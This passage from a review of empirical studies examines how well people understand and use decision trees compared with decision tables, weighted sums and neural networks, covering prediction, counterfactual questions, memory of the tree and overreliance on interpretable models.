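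If trees work in the same way, replacing several tests with one test of a "high-risk profile" could give the tree fewer leaves but make it slower to read, because people would have to look up what the profile means. Repeated conditions might also matter less than expected from the number of tests. These are guesses, though, because a person reading a tree can ignore every branch except the one that applies.

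People also took longer to answer counterfactual questions than to make simple predictions, and got more of them wrong. This agrees with the animal survey, where explaining a change of class was harder than classifying an animal.

### How many leaves count as small

When people follow a single case through a tree, the number of tests on its path matters more than the number of leaves. People with a background in computing followed paths of up to seven tests almost perfectly. The psychology students successfully used a tree of depth three after brief instructions, but they did not try a deeper one.

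A tree with up to about ten leaves can reasonably be called small when the goal is to understand the whole tree, at least if readers have some training and already understand the attributes. On average, participants rated every animal tree as easier than "difficult to comprehend", but over 90% of them found four leaves more comprehensible than ten. When the goal is to discover patterns, about ten leaves is reasonable for experts but too many for many students.

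Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees. Binary trees with a depth limit of three are within the range they tested. A limit of four or five allows up to 16 or 32 leaves, so many of the trees that researchers present as interpretable are outside that range. *Literati*, for example, compares trees with up to about 40 leaves. On one data set, a 20-leaf tree whose tests divide an attribute in more complicated ways had the same training accuracy as a 40-leaf tree with ordinary thresholds. The animal survey gives no evidence that people can take in either tree as a whole, and the more complicated tests may be harder to read.

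Even a very small tree can put off people without a technical background. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to the public, several people did not want to see a tree with two attributes and two levels on the first screen, and one compared it to a computer program. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes an experiment with 231 people in which those with more computing experience preferred trees over text more strongly.

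One person interviewed for *EUCA* asked only to see their own position on the tree, so they could follow the features of their house. Highlighting one path makes a large tree much easier to use for a single prediction, but it does not help someone looking for patterns, because they still have to compare the other branches.

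## How well people use trees compared with other models

Calling trees interpretable implies that people can use them more easily than other kinds of model. A few experiments have tested this, and people generally did better with trees than with models that require exact arithmetic, but worse than with tables.

### Tables, trees and rules

A *decision table* lists combinations of attribute values and the class for each. C4.5's tree for the weather data can be written as a table with one row per leaf, where a dash means that the attribute does not matter:

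| Outlook | Humidity | Windy | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | high | – | N |
| sunny | normal | – | P |
| overcast | – | – | P |
| rain | – | true | N |
| rain | – | false | P |

The table makes the same predictions as the tree, but each attribute has its own column, so a person can find the matching row without following branches.

Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, binary decision trees and if-then rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). The business students in the study answered questions significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with the other formats, and voted tables the easiest to use.

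The two-way tests may have put the trees at a disadvantage. CART's tree for the weather data needs seven leaves and four levels to make the predictions that the table above gives in five rows. A C4.5 tree, with one branch per category, might have come closer to the table. The result is therefore better evidence about trees shaped like CART's than about trees in general.

The students in Allahyari and Lavesson's survey considered trees more understandable than rules, but the survey did not test whether they could use trees better than rules.

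### Following a path or doing the sums

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people recruited online to work out by hand the predictions of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A *logistic regression* multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total is above zero. A neural network chains several sums of this kind. People saw the tree as a diagram, and for the other two models they filled in a worksheet that took them through the arithmetic.

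After each prediction, people answered a "what if" question about what the prediction would be if one attribute had a different value. They could see their earlier calculations but had no worksheet for new ones. The data were artificial and the attributes had names like "a" and "b", so prior knowledge could not help. The analysis covers the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they had really tried.

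| Model | Correct, original case | Correct, "what if" | Correct, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The trees did significantly better than both other models on every measure. With the neural network, people's answers to the "what if" questions were statistically indistinguishable from guesses, and some spent more than half an hour working out its first prediction.

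A score of 77% is not very high when guessing gives 50%. If everyone who could not read the tree guessed, only about 54% of people could read it. By this rough calculation, about 66% would get both questions right, close to the actual 64% in the last column. For logistic regression, the same calculation gives 27% who could do the sums and about 45% with both answers right, compared with an actual 46%. Much of the difference between the models may therefore come from how many people understood what to do. Slack and colleagues suspected that some people had not understood the arithmetic tasks.

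People who could read trees still made mistakes on long paths. Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer needs for each prediction, about three per test in a tree. In one of their trees, a leaf at depth five took 17 operations and a leaf at depth ten took 32. As the number of operations rose, people became slower and less accurate with the trees. Accuracy with the other two models showed no clear trend, perhaps because their number of operations varied much less.

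The worksheet made logistic regression harder than necessary. A person can predict the class by checking whether the total is above zero, but the worksheet also asked them to convert the total into a probability with an exponential formula. However, Slack and colleagues had rotated three of their four data sets, which presumably put the boundary between the classes at an angle. This should favour a weighted sum, because a tree can only approximate a sloping boundary in steps. The trees still did better, so their advantage in this experiment was probably not due to the choice of data.

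### Trees against weights

Weighted sums did better than trees in an experiment that didn't require exact arithmetic. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had a neural network classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes. People saw a surrogate of the network, either a decision tree or a table of weights. The trees had a depth of two or three, and the weighted sums used three or six attributes, but these differences in complexity had no significant effect on people's accuracy.

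The experiment had 340 participants, all recruited online. Another 300 people failed questions about how to read the display and did not take part. One group saw a tree, one saw weights, and one saw a random mixture of the two. Each person first predicted the network's output in 40 trials and saw the actual output after each one. In 40 counterfactual trials, they then tried to reverse the network's prediction by changing one attribute. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others, so the experiment tested both reading and memory, over more than 27,000 trials in total.

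The clearest differences were as follows.

| Data | Task | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Prediction | Tree visible, 78.7% | Tree hidden, 63.9% |
| Wine | Prediction | Tree visible, 74.8% | Tree hidden, 63.9% |
| Mushrooms | Prediction, explanation visible | Tree, 78.7% | Weights, 65.6% |
| Wine | Prediction, explanation hidden | Weights, 72.3% | Tree, 63.9% |
| Wine | Counterfactual | Weights, 43.6% | Tree, 26.8% |

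The better format depended on the data. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the relation between attributes and class is less linear for the mushrooms than for the wines. In a weighted sum, an attribute has the same effect whatever the values of the others, whereas a tree can test it in one branch and ignore it in another. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, which may have made it easier to use.

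### Remembering a tree

Hiding the tree lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points for the wines and 15 for the mushrooms. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people find trees harder to recall than to read and can absorb weights more easily.

An earlier part of their study, in which 24 undergraduates thought aloud while using the explanations, suggests why. To use a tree from memory, a student had to recall the attribute at the root, its threshold, the next attribute on that branch and so on. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. With weights, some students ignored the numbers and remembered only whether a high value counted for or against a class. A person can misremember one weight and still get the right answer, but a mistake at the root of a tree leads to the wrong branch.

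Accuracy did not drop when the weights were hidden, but this is limited evidence that people remembered them. On the mushroom data, people were right only 65.6% of the time even when they could see the weights, so their accuracy had little room to fall. People may also have learned from the network's answers. The experiment had no group that saw those answers without any explanation, so there is no way to tell how much people learned from the weights themselves.

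It is unimportant if people remember a tree poorly when they have it on screen, as a lender's staff might, but it is a drawback when the tree is used to train people.

### Changing a prediction

People in every group found it harder to change the network's prediction than to work it out. With the wine tree, they succeeded in only about a quarter of their attempts. The 50% guessing rate for predictions does not apply here, because most random changes would not reverse the prediction. On the mushroom data, people's results with the tree and with the weights did not differ significantly.

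The students who thought aloud used a tree in two main ways for this task. Some changed the attribute at the root enough to cross its threshold. This is easy to remember, but it sends the case to a different part of the tree, where it may reach a leaf with the same class. Others followed the path to the end and changed the attribute in the last test, since the neighbouring leaf usually had the other class. Some students repeated an earlier change, whichever explanation they saw.

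Even someone who read the tree perfectly could fail, because an attempt succeeded only if it changed the network's prediction. Suppose the tree separates the classes at an alcohol content of 11%, but for a particular wine the network's prediction changes at 11.6%. Raising the alcohol from 10.8% to 11.1% changes the tree's prediction but not the network's. People who had seen a tree made smaller changes than those who had seen weights, perhaps because they were aiming just past a threshold. They were therefore especially likely to fail this way.

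The low success rate may not apply to a CART or C4.5 tree that makes the decisions itself, because a change that leads to a leaf of another class then always changes the prediction. The animal survey, in which people usually answered such questions correctly, is better evidence for these trees.

### What the cognitive model adds

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built CoXAM, a computer model of how people use these explanations. It stores weights and tree nodes in a simulated memory that can fail, and chooses between strategies by weighing their expected success against the time they take. After the researchers adjusted it to each participant's answers, its simulated accuracies had a correlation with participants' real accuracies of 0.91 for predictions and 0.72 for counterfactuals.

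CoXAM repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the counterfactual trials with a tree. When both formats were available, it favored following the tree because its estimated time was 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.1 for a strategy based on weights. The main experiment did not record which strategy people used, and the time estimates rest partly on assumptions, such as one second to read each item.

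These results are plausible explanations of the participants' behaviour, not observations of it. The researchers had fitted CoXAM to the same people's answers, so the close match doesn't show how well it would predict a new group's. The researchers did measure the drop in accuracy when the tree was hidden, so that result holds whether or not CoXAM's explanation of it is correct.

### Conclusions that a tree does not support

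A person may follow a tree correctly and still draw conclusions it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Ninety-nine saw explanations of a decision tree, and 101 saw explanations of a logistic regression. Both models predicted a person's risk of disease from seven measurements.

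Each person saw four explanations: the model itself, a chart of each attribute's importance, a map of the predictions for different values of two attributes, and a sentence describing a change that would alter the prediction. For each explanation, they answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to two statements, only one of which could be settled from that explanation.

Three of the results concern trees specifically:

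- The tree group was about as good as the other group at judging statements that the explanations could settle.
- The tree group was significantly worse at recognising statements that the explanations could not settle.
- People tended to assume that the attribute at the root was the most important one.

The difference between the groups is significant only when all four explanations are combined, and three of these were not tree diagrams. The groups also judged different statements. People who saw the tree itself judged whether blood pressure had the most impact on one person's result, while those who saw the regression equation judged how two attributes would affect the risk together. The tree group's statement may have been more tempting.

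Whether "cannot infer" was the right answer is also debatable. A tree diagram contains everything needed to work out how the model responds to any change in the attributes. Whether it shows which attribute had "the most impact" on a prediction depends on what that phrase means. But under any sensible definition, an attribute's position alone isn't enough to tell, since trees that make identical predictions can have different attributes at the root.

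The other results combine trees and regressions. When people saw the model, only 50% correctly judged the statement that could be determined from it, no better than choosing at random between "true" and "false". The figure for the tree diagram was probably similar, because the statistical analysis found almost no difference between the two models. People did best with the map of predictions, at 85%. People were more confident when they wrongly accepted or rejected a statement that could not be determined from the model than when they recognised that it could not be.

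Xuan and colleagues suggest combining explanations so that each covers what another leaves out, for example by adding a chart of attribute importance. For trees, this could replace one misunderstanding with another, because their chart used Gini importance, which can differ between equivalent trees.

### Whether understanding improves decisions

Someone who can work out a model's prediction may still not know when to ignore it. The most detailed experiments on this question used linear models, not trees. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants saw a model with either two or eight attributes, and were shown either its weights or only its prediction. The researchers built the two models to make the same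 predictions for the same apartments.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Ten of the apartments were ordinary, but the model made large errors on the last two, which were unusual. One of these had three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

People who saw the weights of the two-attribute model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when this would have helped them. People who could see a model's weights were also worse than people who could not at noticing and correcting its large errors.

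This last result held up in the second experiment, which used lower prices, but not in the third, where people made their own estimate before they saw the model. In the fourth, the effect appeared only among people who had not been warned about unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of a visible model may distract people from the case they are judging.

A tree could have the same effect. An applicant with an unusual combination of income and debts reaches a leaf like anyone else, and the path doesn't show that the training data contained few similar people. But a short path contains much less information than eight weights, so people might have more attention left for the applicant. The apartment experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

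A model's format can also affect people's decisions. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as a set of alternative conditions or as a points score. For example, the lender's rule, written as conditions, refuses applicants who have a recent default, or who have both high debts and no savings. The equivalent score gives two points for a recent default, one for high debts and one for no savings, and refuses anyone with at least two points.

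In one experiment, people relied more on a point score than on a set of conditions, but made more costly errors with the score. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using fractional points, people behaved much as they did with the conditions. A format that looks easier may therefore encourage people to trust a model too much.

This experiment is closer to trees than the apartment one, because any tree can be rewritten as a set of alternative conditions. But people read a tree one test at a time, and they might rely on it more or less than on a list. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) reports a related experiment that compared interpretable models with a black box, a model whose workings people cannot see. Interpretable models could lead people to rely on the predictions more than the available information justified, and the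 size of this effect varied between models that seemed equally interpretable.

There is fairly good evidence that people can predict what a small tree will do, but little evidence about whether a tree helps them tell when its prediction is wrong. The tree helped the Cardiff students classify wines, but the system it described was almost always right, so they had little reason to overrule it.

### Why the results differ

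The studies disagree partly because they asked different kinds of questions. For trees, Slack and colleagues found "what if" questions no harder than ordinary predictions, while the animal survey and Bin Rawshan and colleagues found counterfactual questions much harder. In a "what if" question, people are given the change and predict the class, which on a tree only means following another path. Answering a counterfactual question means comparing paths to find the change themselves, so these results are compatible. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change faces the harder, counterfactual question.

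Weights probably did so much better in the wine experiment than in the experiment by Slack and colleagues because people had to do less arithmetic. Slack and colleagues used a worksheet that required exact sums. With the wines, people could estimate the answer from the signs of the weights and from bars that showed how high each value was. A fair comparison of trees and weights should allow such estimates, because people would probably use weights this way in practice. When people can estimate and the relation is close to linear, weights can be at least as useful as a tree.

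Readers' training matters too. People with a computing background classified the animals almost perfectly, while the general public scored 77% with the trees that Slack and colleagues used. Those trees were often deeper and their attributes had no meaning, so training can't explain the whole gap. Xuan and colleagues found that people with more education were better at understanding explanations and recognising their limits, though this result combines trees and regressions.

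In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave interpretability tools to some of 119 people who worked with machine learning. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The result concerns explanatory tools in general, so it only suggests that experts may also look less carefully at a tree when it seems easy to understand.

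When a tree only approximates another model, people's accuracy also depends on how well the tree matches that model. The surrogate trees of Bin Rawshan and colleagues matched the network in 90% of the cases that people saw, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90%, not 100%. If people made slips equally often whether or not the tree matched the network, their score of 78.7% for the mushrooms means that they followed the tree correctly about 86% of the time, and for the wines about 81%. People read these trees somewhat better than their scores suggest, because some of the errors came from the surrogates.
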